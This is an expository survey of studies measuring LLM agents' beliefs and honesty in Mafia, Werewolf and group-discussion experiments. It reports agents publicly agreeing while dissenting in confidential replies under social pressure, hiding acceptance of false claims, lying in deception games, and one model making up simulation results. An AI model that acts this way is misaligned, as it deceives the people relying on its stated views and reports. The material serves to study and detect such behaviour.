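A real change of mind can still be too large or too small. Bayes' rule gives the right size, and it takes its simplest form in *log-odds*, the logarithm of one probability divided by another. Let *b*ₜ(*M*) be an agent's probability that Casey is Mafia after message *t*, and *b*ₜ(*I*) its probability that Casey is innocent. An agent that follows Bayes' rule satisfies

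log [*b*ₜ(*M*) / *b*ₜ(*I*)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*M*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*I*)] = log [P(message | *M*) / P(message | *I*)].

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. The expected update doesn't depend on the agent's prior belief, so the same message should move a trusting villager and a suspicious one by the same amount in log-odds.

Suppose a message is twice as likely if Casey is Mafia as if Casey is innocent. The expected update is log 2 ≈ 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a villager who gave a 50% chance that Casey is Mafia should move to 67%. If the villager moves only to 60%, the observed update is log (0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Dividing the observed update by the expected one gives 0.58, so the villager moved 58% as far as the evidence warranted.

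*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which is the correlation between observed and expected updates over many cases. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The correlation doesn't show whether updates are the right size. An agent that always moves 58% as far as it should still has a correlation of 1, so a study also has to report the slope of the line that best fits observed against expected updates. An agent's beliefs can drift steadily even when the correlation and slope are both 1. If an agent adds 0.3 to the log-odds of Casey's guilt after every message, on top of the correct update, both numbers stay at 1, but after ten messages its odds are about 20 times too high. The fitted line's intercept,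 which is 0.3 in this case, would reveal the drift.

Imran and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained to predict text. In one case, the model compared William Shakespeare and Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author. The researchers measured the probability the model gave the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" for each author, and how much that sentence changed the model's odds between the two. The expected update came from the model's own probabilities, so the test measures consistency, not literary knowledge.

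Larger models were more coherent. Imran and colleagues list coherence scores from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Every model they tested updated its beliefs too little, with listed slopes between 0.30 and 0.48. The researchers couldn't fully explain this, but it seemed related to how low a probability the models assigned to the evidence sentences.

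Another test doesn't require estimating how strong the evidence in each message is. An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have moved. So if the agent starts at probability *p*, and its assumptions about the game are sound, its squared changes over a whole game add up on average to at most *p*(1 − *p*). For a villager who starts at one in three, the limit is 0.222. An agent that moves between 30% and 60% five times reaches 5 × 0.3² = 0.45. One such game proves nothing, but an average above 0.222 over many games would mean that the agent's answers move more than its evidence can justify. Some of the excess may still be sampling noise.

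### How coherence fades during a game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to agents in games, using both their answers to private questions and beliefs decoded from their activations. The expected updates are easiest to compute in the paper's repeated matrix games, where the prompt states how often each type of opponent plays A. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, seeing A once should raise the log-odds of the second type over the first by log(0.63/0.28) ≈ 0.81.

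Poker bets and spoken clues have no stated probabilities, so Sobotka and colleagues took them from the model that made the move. In The Chameleon, they gave the speaking model the same history twice, once as the chameleon and once as a player who knew the secret word, and compared how likely it was to give its actual clue in each role. Copies of one model filled every seat, so these probabilities describe how the opponents really play. This avoids guessing the players' habits, the main difficulty in computing a posterior for a social game.

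The method would be harder to use in Mafia, where players speak in whole paragraphs. If a Mafia member is 5% more likely than an innocent player to say each word of a 50-word message, they are 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11 times as likely to say the whole message. The method could therefore treat quirks of style too small for any listener to notice as strong evidence that the speaker is in the Mafia.

Coherence fell during play in all three games. Decoded beliefs were at first much more coherent than the models' answers, but their coherence score fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. For Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games, the slope started near 1 and then dropped, which means the model still updated in the right direction on the whole but reacted less and less to new evidence.

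Some of this decline could come from the measurement. After six As and two Bs in the example above, the odds are 34 to 1 for the second type, a probability of 97%. Another A should raise the odds to about 77 to 1, but the probability only to 98.7%. A probe that rarely gives extreme probabilities will show almost no change, and on the log-odds scale this counts as a large failure to update. This explanation is much less convincing for The Chameleon, where the third clue leaves plenty of doubt about who the chameleon is.

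Llama also seems to store the history unevenly. In round 15 of the matrix games, probes quickly learned to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations, and were slowest to learn the middle moves. This doesn't prove that the middle moves had less influence. A researcher could test for influence by shuffling the earlier rounds. The opponent's strategy is fixed, so the order of its past moves carries no information, and shuffling them shouldn't change the belief.

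GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, also became less coherent over the matrix games, but more slowly than models that answered immediately. A newer study, *From Prompts to Posteriors* by Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), finds a much larger benefit from reasoning. Models had to classify invented proteins into eight classes from up to six experiments, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. When models reasoned first, their beliefs matched the correct posterior almost exactly however many experiments they had seen, but without reasoning, their beliefs were far from it after a few experiments.

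When Filbry and colleagues made the probabilities too complicated to work out by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. It came close to the right answer once it could run code.

A Mafia player has no such list of probabilities, so it has to estimate how much more likely a Mafia member is than a villager to defend Casey. A current reasoning model that updates badly in Mafia is therefore more likely to be making a wrong assumption about the other players than to be unable to apply Bayes' rule.

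The same study points to a problem with putting each private question to a separate copy of an agent. When each of three models gave probabilities for related events in separate conversations, its answers contradicted one another in more than half of cases, for almost every model and type of contradiction. When the models answered in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A trajectory will be more coherent if the agent gives its suspicion of every player in a single answer.

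### What an accusation does to a listener

The most detailed study of belief changes in a hidden-role game, *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines accusations. It uses recordings of 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between language-model agents, with two wolves in each game. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or directly accused it. On a sample of 150, these labels matched the human consensus 96% of the time.

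The researchers then showed the games to 40 configurations of open-weight models, ranging from 1 to 120 billion parameters. Some models appear twice, with and without reasoning. Each configuration took the position of a surviving player on the village's side and read a game up to the message. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the message, along with its earlier ratings, and reported how far its belief about each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

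Before the accusation, the models could partly tell the teams apart. On average, models in the smallest size group rated true wolves 0.80 points more suspicious than true villagers, and models above 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points more suspicious. After a villager made a direct accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 and suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51. Accusations by wolves worked nearly as well, raising suspicion of the accused by 0.74 and lowering suspicion of the accuser by 0.34. Milder expressions of suspicion changed suspicion of the accused about half as much as direct accusations, or less.

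How much a model's suspicion of the accused rose depended far more on whether the model trusted the accuser than on whether the accuser deserved that trust. When a model already believed that the accuser was on the village's side, its suspicion rose by 0.94 if that belief was correct and by 0.96 if the accuser was really a wolf. Whether the accusation was correct also made little difference.

Following a trusted wolf isn't necessarily bad reasoning. A model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager should treat its accusations like a villager's, so the error lies in the earlier belief. A worked example gives a better standard. Suppose Casey accuses Logan. Assume that both teams accuse equally often, that wolves never accuse their partner and otherwise choose at random, and that villagers are twice as likely to pick any given wolf as any given villager. For a villager who has no other evidence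 about Logan, Bayes' rule gives the changes in the second column below. The other columns show how far the models' suspicion of the accused shifted when the accuser was a wolf:

| Listener's view of the accuser | Logan's probability of being a wolf | Up to 4B parameters | 30B or more | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (10% wolf in the example) | 38% → 52% | +0.72 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
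| Neutral (33%) | 33% → 39% | +0.50 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| Distrusted (80%) | 24% → 12% | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

An accusation from a probable wolf should make the accused look more innocent, because wolves protect their partners. Small models instead become more suspicious of the accused. The larger open-weight models barely change their suspicion of the accused, although their suspicion of the accuser rises by 0.47. The last column comes from a preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose suspicion of the accused clearly moved in the right direction. Across all levels of trust, it fell slightly after a direct accusation by a wolf and rose by 0.52 after one by a villager.

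The example also shows that a neutral listener shouldn't always believe an accusation. If villagers accuse people at random, Logan's probability of being a wolf falls from 33% to 27%, because the accusation is evidence only that Logan isn't Casey's partner. Whether the open-weight models were too credulous on average therefore depends on how accurate villagers' accusations were in these games. The results for distrusted accusers are better evidence of a weakness, because an accusation from a distrusted player should make the accused look more innocent even if villagers are fairly good at finding wolves.

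The design may have affected the size of the shifts. Showing a model its earlier rating can anchor its next answer, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They chose this method to focus the model on the new message instead of having it judge the whole game again, and they haven't compared the two approaches. Asking directly for a shift may also suggest that there should be one, although "no shift" was the most common answer in every size group. The scale makes the shifts hard to compare with Bayes' rule, because a shift of +1 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in log-odds. A follow-up study could ask for probabilities before and after the message in separate copies of the context, and repeat each question enough times to average out the noise.

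### Finding out what caused a change

A trajectory shows that suspicion of Gray rose after Logan spoke, but not what would have happened if Logan had said something else. Other players might have turned on Gray anyway. To find out, a researcher can save the complete state of the game, including every agent's context, and play on from that point many times.

Karpov's preprint tries this on three consecutive messages from the game described above. For each message, MafiaScope played five continuations from just before it, so that the speaker produced a new message, and five from just after it, with the original message in place. This made 30 continuations, or *forks*:

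| Message | Gray eliminated, starting before the message | Gray eliminated, starting after it | Difference in suspicion of Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan turns suspicion on Gray | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +0.10 |
| Finley joins in | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | +0.18 |
| Casey agrees | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.00 |

The experiment does not establish that Finley's message raised Gray's chance of elimination. The rate doubled from 2 of 5 to 4 of 5, but a difference at least that large would arise about half the time if the message had no effect (*p* ≈ 0.52). Karpov therefore presents the experiment as a demonstration of the method. The experiment also compares three messages on four outcomes, so there were twelve opportunities for a striking result to arise by chance.

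The results in the table are noisy. No messages come between Logan's and Finley's, so the forks taken just after Logan's message and those taken just before Finley's should start from the same state. Yet Gray was eliminated in 4 of 5 games in one set and 2 of 5 in the other. Chance alone therefore produced a gap as large as the apparent effect of Finley's message.

Even with more forks, this design compares a message with what the same speaker would probably have said instead. Finley is Mafia and has good reason to join an attack on an innocent player, so most of its new messages may also criticise Gray. Then the two sets of forks would give similar results even if Finley's criticism doomed Gray. To measure the effect of the criticism, a researcher has to replace it with something different, such as a neutral remark or silence.

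Karpov's later version replaces messages on a larger scale. It uses 11 points from five games at which a player was about to announce a vote. At each point, the model generates 500 possible messages, and a program selects 19 that cover different vote targets and differ widely in wording. Adding the original message gives 20 versions of each decision, or 220 continuations in total.

The town won 26 of the 220 games. It won 9 of the 160 that started from eight points Karpov chose because the player was voting for an innocent, and 17 of the 60 that started from three points chosen at random. We can learn little about the messages from this difference because the situations also differed. At two of the three random points, the player was voting for an actual Mafia member.

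The Mafia won all 11 continuations that used the original message, but each version was played only once, so this is weak evidence that some replacements would have saved the town. If the original messages were no worse than the replacements at the same points, the Mafia would still win all 11 about one time in five. The replacements also change both the vote and the wording, so even a reliable improvement wouldn't show which change caused it.

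A firm claim requires testing fewer versions and repeating each one many more times. Suppose a message raises the chance of Gray's elimination from 40% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about 28 continuations with the message and 28 without it. Karpov's experiment had five of each. Correcting for twelve comparisons raises the requirement to about 45 of each. If the message only raises the chance from 60% to 80%, even a single comparison needs about 90 of each.

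Running this many continuations is practical because they don't need private questions. A full game takes about 27 model calls, so 56 continuations take at most about 1,500. Researchers studying persuasion can often stop before the vote and ask the listeners whom they suspect immediately after the original or replacement message, before the rest of the discussion adds randomness. They need to continue to the vote only if they want to know whether the change in belief affected what the agents did.

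## Comparing what agents say in public with what they answer in private

A message can change only what listeners believe or only what they say. To tell these cases apart, researchers need both the transcript and the agents' private answers. They have to match each public message with a private answer about the same claim, given at the same moment.

### Crossing the private answer with the public message

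Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, recorded both for groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question while some of the agents pushed a false answer. A judge model labelled each public message by its stance on the false answer. It also labelled each private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain. Leaving out the mixed and uncertain answers, the labels combine as follows, in plainer terms than the paper's:

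| Public message | True answer in private | False answer in private |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the false answer | Open correction | Contradiction |
| Hedges | Accommodation | Hidden acceptance |
| Ignores it | Silent knowledge | Hidden acceptance |
| Endorses it | Agreement in public only | Open acceptance |

A reader of the transcript can tell which row a message belongs in, but not which column. An agent that ignores the false answer in public may know it is wrong or may have accepted it.

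In Mafia, the same table could track a false accusation, such as "Casey is Mafia" when Casey is a villager. A researcher would need a separate table for each team, because a villager who privately thinks Casey is innocent but joins the accusation is giving in to the group, while a Mafia member who does the same is lying to win.

### Matching each answer to the right moment

Huang and colleagues ask the private question between rounds, but the agents speak one after another within a round. The fifth of ten speakers has heard four messages since the last private question and will hear five more before the next one. Its answer before the round therefore can't take the first four messages into account, while its answer after the round may reflect a belief it formed after speaking. If Logan rejects the false answer and a later speaker then persuades Logan to accept it, Logan's private answer after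 the round will make it look as though Logan spoke against its own belief.

Two pairings avoid this problem because no other agent speaks between the message and the private answer. One pairs the first speaker's message with its answer from before the round, and the other pairs the last speaker's message with its answer from after the round. The speaking order changes at random every round, so these messages come from different agents. The first-speaker pairing is cleaner because the last speaker has its own message in context when it answers and may just stay consistent with it.

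Karpov's MafiaScope avoids this problem because it asks questions after every message, including just before each agent speaks. Huang and colleagues needed far fewer calls, but they could cleanly pair private answers with public statements for only some of the turns.

### Adopting a false answer without endorsing it

In each conversation, ten copies of one model spoke once per round for 16 rounds and could see the last five rounds. Zero, one or three of them were attackers, told to argue for a particular false answer, for example that Muriel Spark wrote *The Kraken Wakes* (the author is John Wyndham). The other agents had ordinary personas, such as a historian or a teacher, and were not warned about the attackers. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions from three datasets. Huang and colleagues chose questions that a separate model often answered correctly and almost never answered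 with the chosen false answer.

Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents gave the false answer in private at the end. With one attacker the figure was 44.8%, and with three it was 60.5%. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rates ranged from 19% to 74% with one attacker and from 27% to 81% with three.

The transcripts show much less of this change. Once an attacker had spoken, ordinary agents in the three-attacker groups gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%. When the private answer was false, the public message endorsed the falsehood 34.3% of the time, ignored it 36.6%, hedged 21.2% and rejected it 7.4%. Agents therefore hid their acceptance, by ignoring the falsehood or hedging, in about 58% of these turns. Agents with the true answer in private rarely endorsed the false one in public (2.3% of their turns),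 but they rejected it only 61.9% of the time.

In one conversation, three attackers insisted that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, not Amsterdam. An agent called Grace answered "Orchies" in private before and after the second round. In the chat, Grace wrote that many participants had come across Amsterdam, said it appreciated the attackers' confidence and asked what could explain the discrepancy. The judge labelled this hedging, and a person reading the chat would probably think Grace was undecided.

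Timing explains very little of the gap between what agents answer in private and what they say in public. For first speakers, 50.7% of private answers were false and 19.8% of messages endorsed the false claim. For last speakers, 49.8% of private answers were false and 22.0% of messages endorsed the claim. Agents whose private answers were false both before and after the round still hedged or ignored the claim in 57.6% of their messages.

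An agent's public statements help predict whether it will change its private answer. Among first speakers who held the true answer before the round, 27.8% of those who endorsed the falsehood had adopted it by the end, compared with 1.8% of those who rejected it. Endorsing the falsehood may have made these agents more likely to switch, or they may already have been unsure. To find out which, a researcher would have to replace the endorsement with a rejection and continue the conversation from there.

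Agents also switched more often when more of the other ordinary agents had switched. The chance of switching in a round rose from 9% when none had switched to 66% when at least five had. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the falsehood spreading from agent to agent. That is plausible, but the same pattern would also appear if the model barely knew the answers to some questions. On those questions, many agents would switch early, and the remaining agents would switch easily too.

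Knowing the answer beforehand did little to protect agents. On one dataset, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both knew 85% of the facts, but with three attackers, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%. The presence of other ordinary agents didn't reliably help either. A single ordinary agent facing one attacker adopted the falsehood 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% in the group of ten, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

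### Does the private answer give the agent's own view?

The private question included the instruction to answer "based on your knowledge and what was discussed", which an agent could follow by summarising the chat. To test for this, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the saved contexts and asked the same agents new questions at the same points. They could do this because no private answer had entered the chat.

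At the end of the three-attacker conversations in this sample, 58.8% of agents gave the false answer to the original question. When agents were asked what they themselves believed and told they could disagree with the discussion, 53.1% gave the false answer. Of the agents that had answered the original question falsely, 86.4% repeated the false answer when asked for their own belief, and 9.1% returned to the correct one. Hiding which messages were the agent's own made almost no difference (53.9% gave the false answer), so a wish to stay consistent with its public statements can't explain the result.

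A third question was only about what the group had concluded. Agents could distinguish this from their own view, since 13.7% of the time an agent reported that the group had settled on the falsehood but gave the true answer as its own. The original question therefore mostly measured the agents' own answers, though a small share of the false answers came from agents summarising the group's conclusion. That share varied by model. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Google's Gemma 4, but only from 74.0% to 71.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

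The labels come from a single judge model, so Huang and colleagues had a second judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabel 200 private answers. After weighting to match the full data, the judges agreed on 87.5% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions. The reported κ of 0.82 implies a *p*ₑ of about 0.30. Correcting all the labels for the second judge's disagreements would lower the final rate with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%, which changes nothing important.

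The second judge did not check the public messages, which are harder to label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss implicit endorsements. But even if every hedge by an agent with a false private answer were an endorsement, more than a third of such agents' messages would still ignore the claim, so a smaller gap between public messages and private answers would remain.

### Agreeing in public and disagreeing off the record

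Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, found the opposite mismatch. Two copies of a model discuss for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles lead them towards opposite sides. On each turn, the agent states a decision and its reasons twice, once for the other participant and once in a reply that the prompt describes as confidential. Only the public version enters the shared history.

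The experiment varies what one agent, the target, stands to lose. In two conditions, the target could lose something by disagreeing, because the other agent has supported it in the past or because it will depend on that agent in the future. In two others, the added background gives the target reasons to stick to its role. The fifth condition is a baseline with no added background. No prompt tells the agents to agree or to persuade anyone. There are 750 runs, covering ten models, three decisions and five conditions, with five repeats of each combination.

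In the baseline, the target's public and confidential decisions differed on 2.8% of turns. With background that supported its role, they differed on 0.5%, so extra social detail does not by itself separate the two. When disagreement was costly, they differed on 39.9%. The average hides a very wide spread between models:

| Model | Past support | Future dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 90.7% |
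| Grok 4 | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Each percentage is based on 75 turns, but these come from only 15 conversations about three decisions, and turns in the same conversation aren't independent. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the models in the middle of the table could easily change with other scenarios.

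The paper also reports how often the target's public and confidential decisions each matched the other agent's, which helps show the direction of the differences between them. Averaged over the models, making disagreement costly raised public agreement from about 2% to 49% and had a smaller effect on confidential agreement, which rose from about 3% to 18%. These figures imply that in about 89% of the mismatches the target agreed in public and disagreed in confidence, and in the other 11% it did the reverse.

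Some agents explained their public positions in their confidential replies. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote that it had sided with the committee in public partly to honour its sponsor's influence, and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient.

### Why a confidential answer may not be a belief

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues describe the confidential answer as a second output that the model produces for a different audience, and they decline to call it the agent's real opinion. Both answers come from the same model, prompted with the same roles and pressures. The promise of confidentiality is also part of the prompt and may affect what the model writes. In fiction and memoirs, people who speak off the record often admit to doubts and ulterior motives. A model trained on such writing may produce similar admissions whether or not anything like those doubts or motives shaped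 its public answer.

Their scenarios also have no correct answer to check against. The target's role gives it reasons to prefer one side, so its confidential reply may only restate the role.

Their caution is right, but the low baseline rates suggest that the promise of confidentiality does not produce dissent by itself. If it did, the public and private answers should also have differed when disagreement carried no penalty, and they almost never did. The framing mattered when the agent had a reason to say something different in public.

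In a hidden-role game, a researcher can measure the effect of the framing directly by asking the same question in three copies of an agent's context, which are then discarded. The first copy contains only the question "Is Casey Mafia?" The second also says that nobody else will see the answer, and the third says that everyone will. If the answers in the last two differ, the answer depends on its audience. The answer in the first copy shows which audience the model assumes when the question mentions none. The game engine also records who is Mafia, so the researcher can check the answers against the truth, which isn't possible in the promotion scenario. This check works at least for Mafia members, because they know the truth.

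### Compliance and acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish *compliance*, agreeing in public without changing one's mind, from *acceptance*, changing one's private judgement. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, unanimous majorities mainly produced compliance. Later research found that persistent minorities tend to change private judgement more than public behaviour. Huang and colleagues compare their result to this effect of minorities, since three of their ten agents were attackers. The off-the-record study found mostly compliance.

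The comparison with human minorities may be apt, but the experiments differ in more basic ways:

| | Factual discussion | Off-the-record debate |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Confident claims, with no penalty for disagreeing | A cost to disagreeing |
| Source of the agent's first view | The model's own knowledge | A role in the prompt |
| Public message | Free conversation | Begins with one of two decisions |
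| Private question | Mentions the discussion as a basis for the answer | Promises confidentiality |

The kind of pressure probably matters most. A confident claim from another participant is some evidence about who wrote a novel, so it can change an agent's private answer. An agent that has changed its mind has no particular reason to say so. A sponsor's goodwill gives an agent a reason to agree in public, but it isn't evidence that the candidate deserves promotion.

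The source of an agent's first view adds to this effect. A role stays in the prompt, where the agent rereads it before every answer, but a remembered fact has nothing in the context to support it against 16 rounds of contradiction. The format of the public message also matters, because an agent that must open with "endorse" or "do not endorse" can't hide a change of mind by talking about something else.

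*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) goes furthest in building compliance into the design. Sixteen of 20 agents receive a private belief opposing a policy, along with a wish to fit in. Before the discussion, they answer a separate question after being told that "nobody else can see your response," and their answers confirm that they hold the assigned belief. In the discussion, 64% to 94% of them conform, depending on the model. When the prompts leave out both the wish to fit in and the claim that others support the policy, 52% to 92% still conform, so those instructions don't explain all of the conformity.

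But YS asked agents the private question only before the discussion, so the experiment can't show that agents still disagreed when they conformed. YS also counts neutral statements as conformity, so a hedged message counts as conforming in YS but as not endorsing in Huang and colleagues' study. Part of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they score messages.

GPT-OSS-120B took part in both experiments. It conformed in public 91.9% of the time when its prompt told it to disagree in private. Under attack, it adopted the falsehood in private more slowly than the other five models but ended with the highest rate of false answers. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the opposite patterns.

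Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measure compliance and acceptance in one design. Each agent holds some of the clues to a problem, and the group usually needs to pool them. The measures cover rounds in which an agent's previous private answer differs from the majority of the statements it can see. In a share *c* of these rounds, the agent then states the majority's answer. For a share *a* of those statements, a private call on the same input also gives the majority's answer. The paper calls *c* the withholding rate, but it includes agents that have been persuaded. Compliance in the strict sense makes up *c*(1 − *a*) of the rounds, and acceptance with public agreement makes up *ca*. For example, if *c* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9, 6% of the rounds are compliance and 54% are acceptance.

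The distinction affects whether a group can recover from a wrong majority. In the paper's mathematical model, a small correct minority grows only if *c* is below

*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*),

where γ is the rate at which agents that face dissent move from wrong answers to right ones, minus the rate at which they move back. If γ is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 when *a* is 0.2 but only 0.2 when *a* is 0.8. If agents comply without ever accepting, *a* is 0 and the limit is 1, because the correct answer survives in private and can come back.

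Instructions and reasoning changed these rates in experiments with nine models. Agents went along with the majority less often when told to answer honestly and more often when told to value cohesion. Models that reasoned before answering dissented more in public but also adopted the majority's answer in private more often, and turning their reasoning off made this private adoption less common. So the same model can lean towards compliance or acceptance depending on its settings. Mansuri and colleagues treat the private answers as measurements rather than as proof of belief. Researchers can also check agents' activations. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found that some agents that yield to a majority still represent the premise behind their original answer.

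### Misjudging what the group privately thinks

When public and private views differ, agents that judge a group by its public comments may misjudge what its members privately think. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 480 workplace scenarios, such as deciding whether a bank should let an unusual transfer proceed, block it or send it for review. Four copies of a model first decide alone. They then read comments that hint at a wrong decision without stating a vote, make a public decision, and estimate what the group privately thinks. The researchers compare each estimate with the majority of the other three agents' private decisions.

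Across nine models, these estimates were wrong 55.6% to 77.1% of the time. Random guessing among the three options would be wrong about 67% of the time. An agent that gave its own private decision as its estimate would probably have done much better, because the other agents were copies of the same model with the same facts.

The design makes this error likely because the comments come from the dataset, not the agents, so they contain no information about what these agents thought. The result shows that models take such hints at face value, even when their own judgement of the case would be a better guide. It doesn't show how well an agent would interpret comments that other agents had written.

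The comments also made public decisions less accurate, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. The largest fall was for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47.3% of scenarios, at least three of the four Qwen agents were right in private and at most one was still right in public. Neutral comments reduced accuracy much less for most models, so the hints mattered more than the extra text.

The differences between models don't support the simple explanation that agents followed a consensus they had imagined. Qwen 2.5 7B misjudged the group least often but lost the most accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged it most often and lost only 16.4 points. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their averages whether a wrong estimate caused a wrong decision. When they showed agents the others' real private decisions, 62% to 100% of the agents that had abandoned a correct decision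 returned to it. Seeing those decisions may have corrected the agents' picture of the group, but it also gave them three more opinions about the case, most of them correct.

In Mafia, a player could create the same false impression by saying something like "I think we all have doubts about Casey". To see whether this worked, a researcher can privately ask each listener how many others suspect Casey, and grade the answers the way Karpov grades second-order beliefs.

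### Finding a standard for lies

Researchers can also use an agent's private answer to judge whether its public statement was honest, as *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) does in an eight-player version of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it omitted, distorted or invented something or diverted attention. The other players rate the same statement, and the researchers score their ratings against the speaker's report.

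Asking speakers whether their own statements were deceptive can reveal misleading omissions that checking facts cannot. But in *WOLF*, the two teams reported deception at similar rates. Werewolves marked 56 of their 74 statements as deceptive (76%), and ordinary villagers marked 107 of 150 (71%), although villagers have little reason to deceive. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often reported hedging or cautious omissions as deception. The question may also prompt agents to find something deceptive in an ordinary remark.

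The paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract puts the share of deceptive werewolf turns at 31% and refers to more than 7,000 statements, while the table with the figures above covers 324. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed 71% to 73% of the time. But speakers marked about 70% of all statements as deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would have scored about the same.

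*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks what agents say against the game engine's log instead of relying on self-reports. In its game, which resembles Among Us, five Geese do tasks and one Duck tries to kill them. A language model extracts checkable claims from each message, such as "I was in the kitchen" or "I saw Alice there". A program then compares each claim with where the speaker had been and whom it could have seen. A person who checked 200 claims found that the system had read and judged 199 of them correctly.

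Over 270 games with three frontier models, 15.1% of the Geese's checkable claims about locations and sightings were false. The researchers classified accusations by the evidence available to the speaker: 45.0% rested on something the accuser had seen, 43.4% on another player's earlier accusation in the same meeting, and 11.5% on neither. Of all the Duck's checkable claims, 22.1% were false. The two rates of false claims cover different kinds of statement, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a false claim is clearly weak evidence that the speaker is the Duck.

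The Geese have no reason to lie about where they were, so most of their false claims are probably mistakes. The log can't confirm this because it records what an agent saw, not what it later believed. A private question just before the agent speaks would reveal that belief. Suppose the log shows that a player was in Electrical, but the player tells the others it was in Storage. The public claim is a lie if the player's private answer is "Electrical", but looks like an honest mistake if the private answer is also "Storage".

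This test would wrongly classify a player as mistaken if it keeps up its cover story in private. Comparing its private answers with the log can also help here, since an agent that answers correctly about every room except the one where it committed a murder is unlikely to have a bad memory. When activations are available, a deception probe can provide separate evidence.

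## Comparing beliefs with votes and moves

A villager may say in private that Casey is probably Mafia and then vote to eliminate Logan. The villager may have had a strategic reason to vote against its belief, it may have failed to use the belief when voting, or the private question may have measured the belief wrongly. The answer and the vote alone don't show which of these happened.

### Why a vote can depart from a belief

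Mafia members have a strategic reason not to vote for their partner, but innocent players can also have strategic reasons to vote for someone other than their main suspect. Suppose a villager suspects Drew most and Casey second, but everyone else's votes are split evenly between Casey and Logan. A vote for Drew would achieve nothing, so the villager does better to vote for Casey. To test for this, a researcher can copy the agent's context and change only the effect of its vote. If the villager votes for Drew after reading that its vote alone will decide the elimination, the original vote was probably strategic. An agent can also act on a different goal. In one of Joshi's chess games, the model captured a piece for ordinary tactical reasons although it thought a different piece was royal.

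If the villager still doesn't vote for Drew when its vote decides the outcome, it may be failing to use its belief. This is more likely if the villager names Drew every time a researcher asks, across several wordings of the question, and votes for Drew once its answer is in the context.

An agent's answer about its beliefs may not match its vote because the measurement is wrong. In that case, repeated answers may differ from one another, or a second measure, such as an activation probe, may match the vote instead of the answer. If the mismatch shrinks when the researcher averages ten answers instead of using one, at least part of it was noise.

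### How often MafiaScope's agents vote for their top suspect

In the July 2026 preprint, Karpov compares each innocent agent's vote with the last suspicion ranking it gave before voting. The agents voted for their top suspect in 64.9% of 74 cases (95% interval 54.0% to 75.7%), while random votes among the other living players would have matched 27.3% of the time. The later version reports a match rate of 86.3% for a later batch, where chance was 23.5%.

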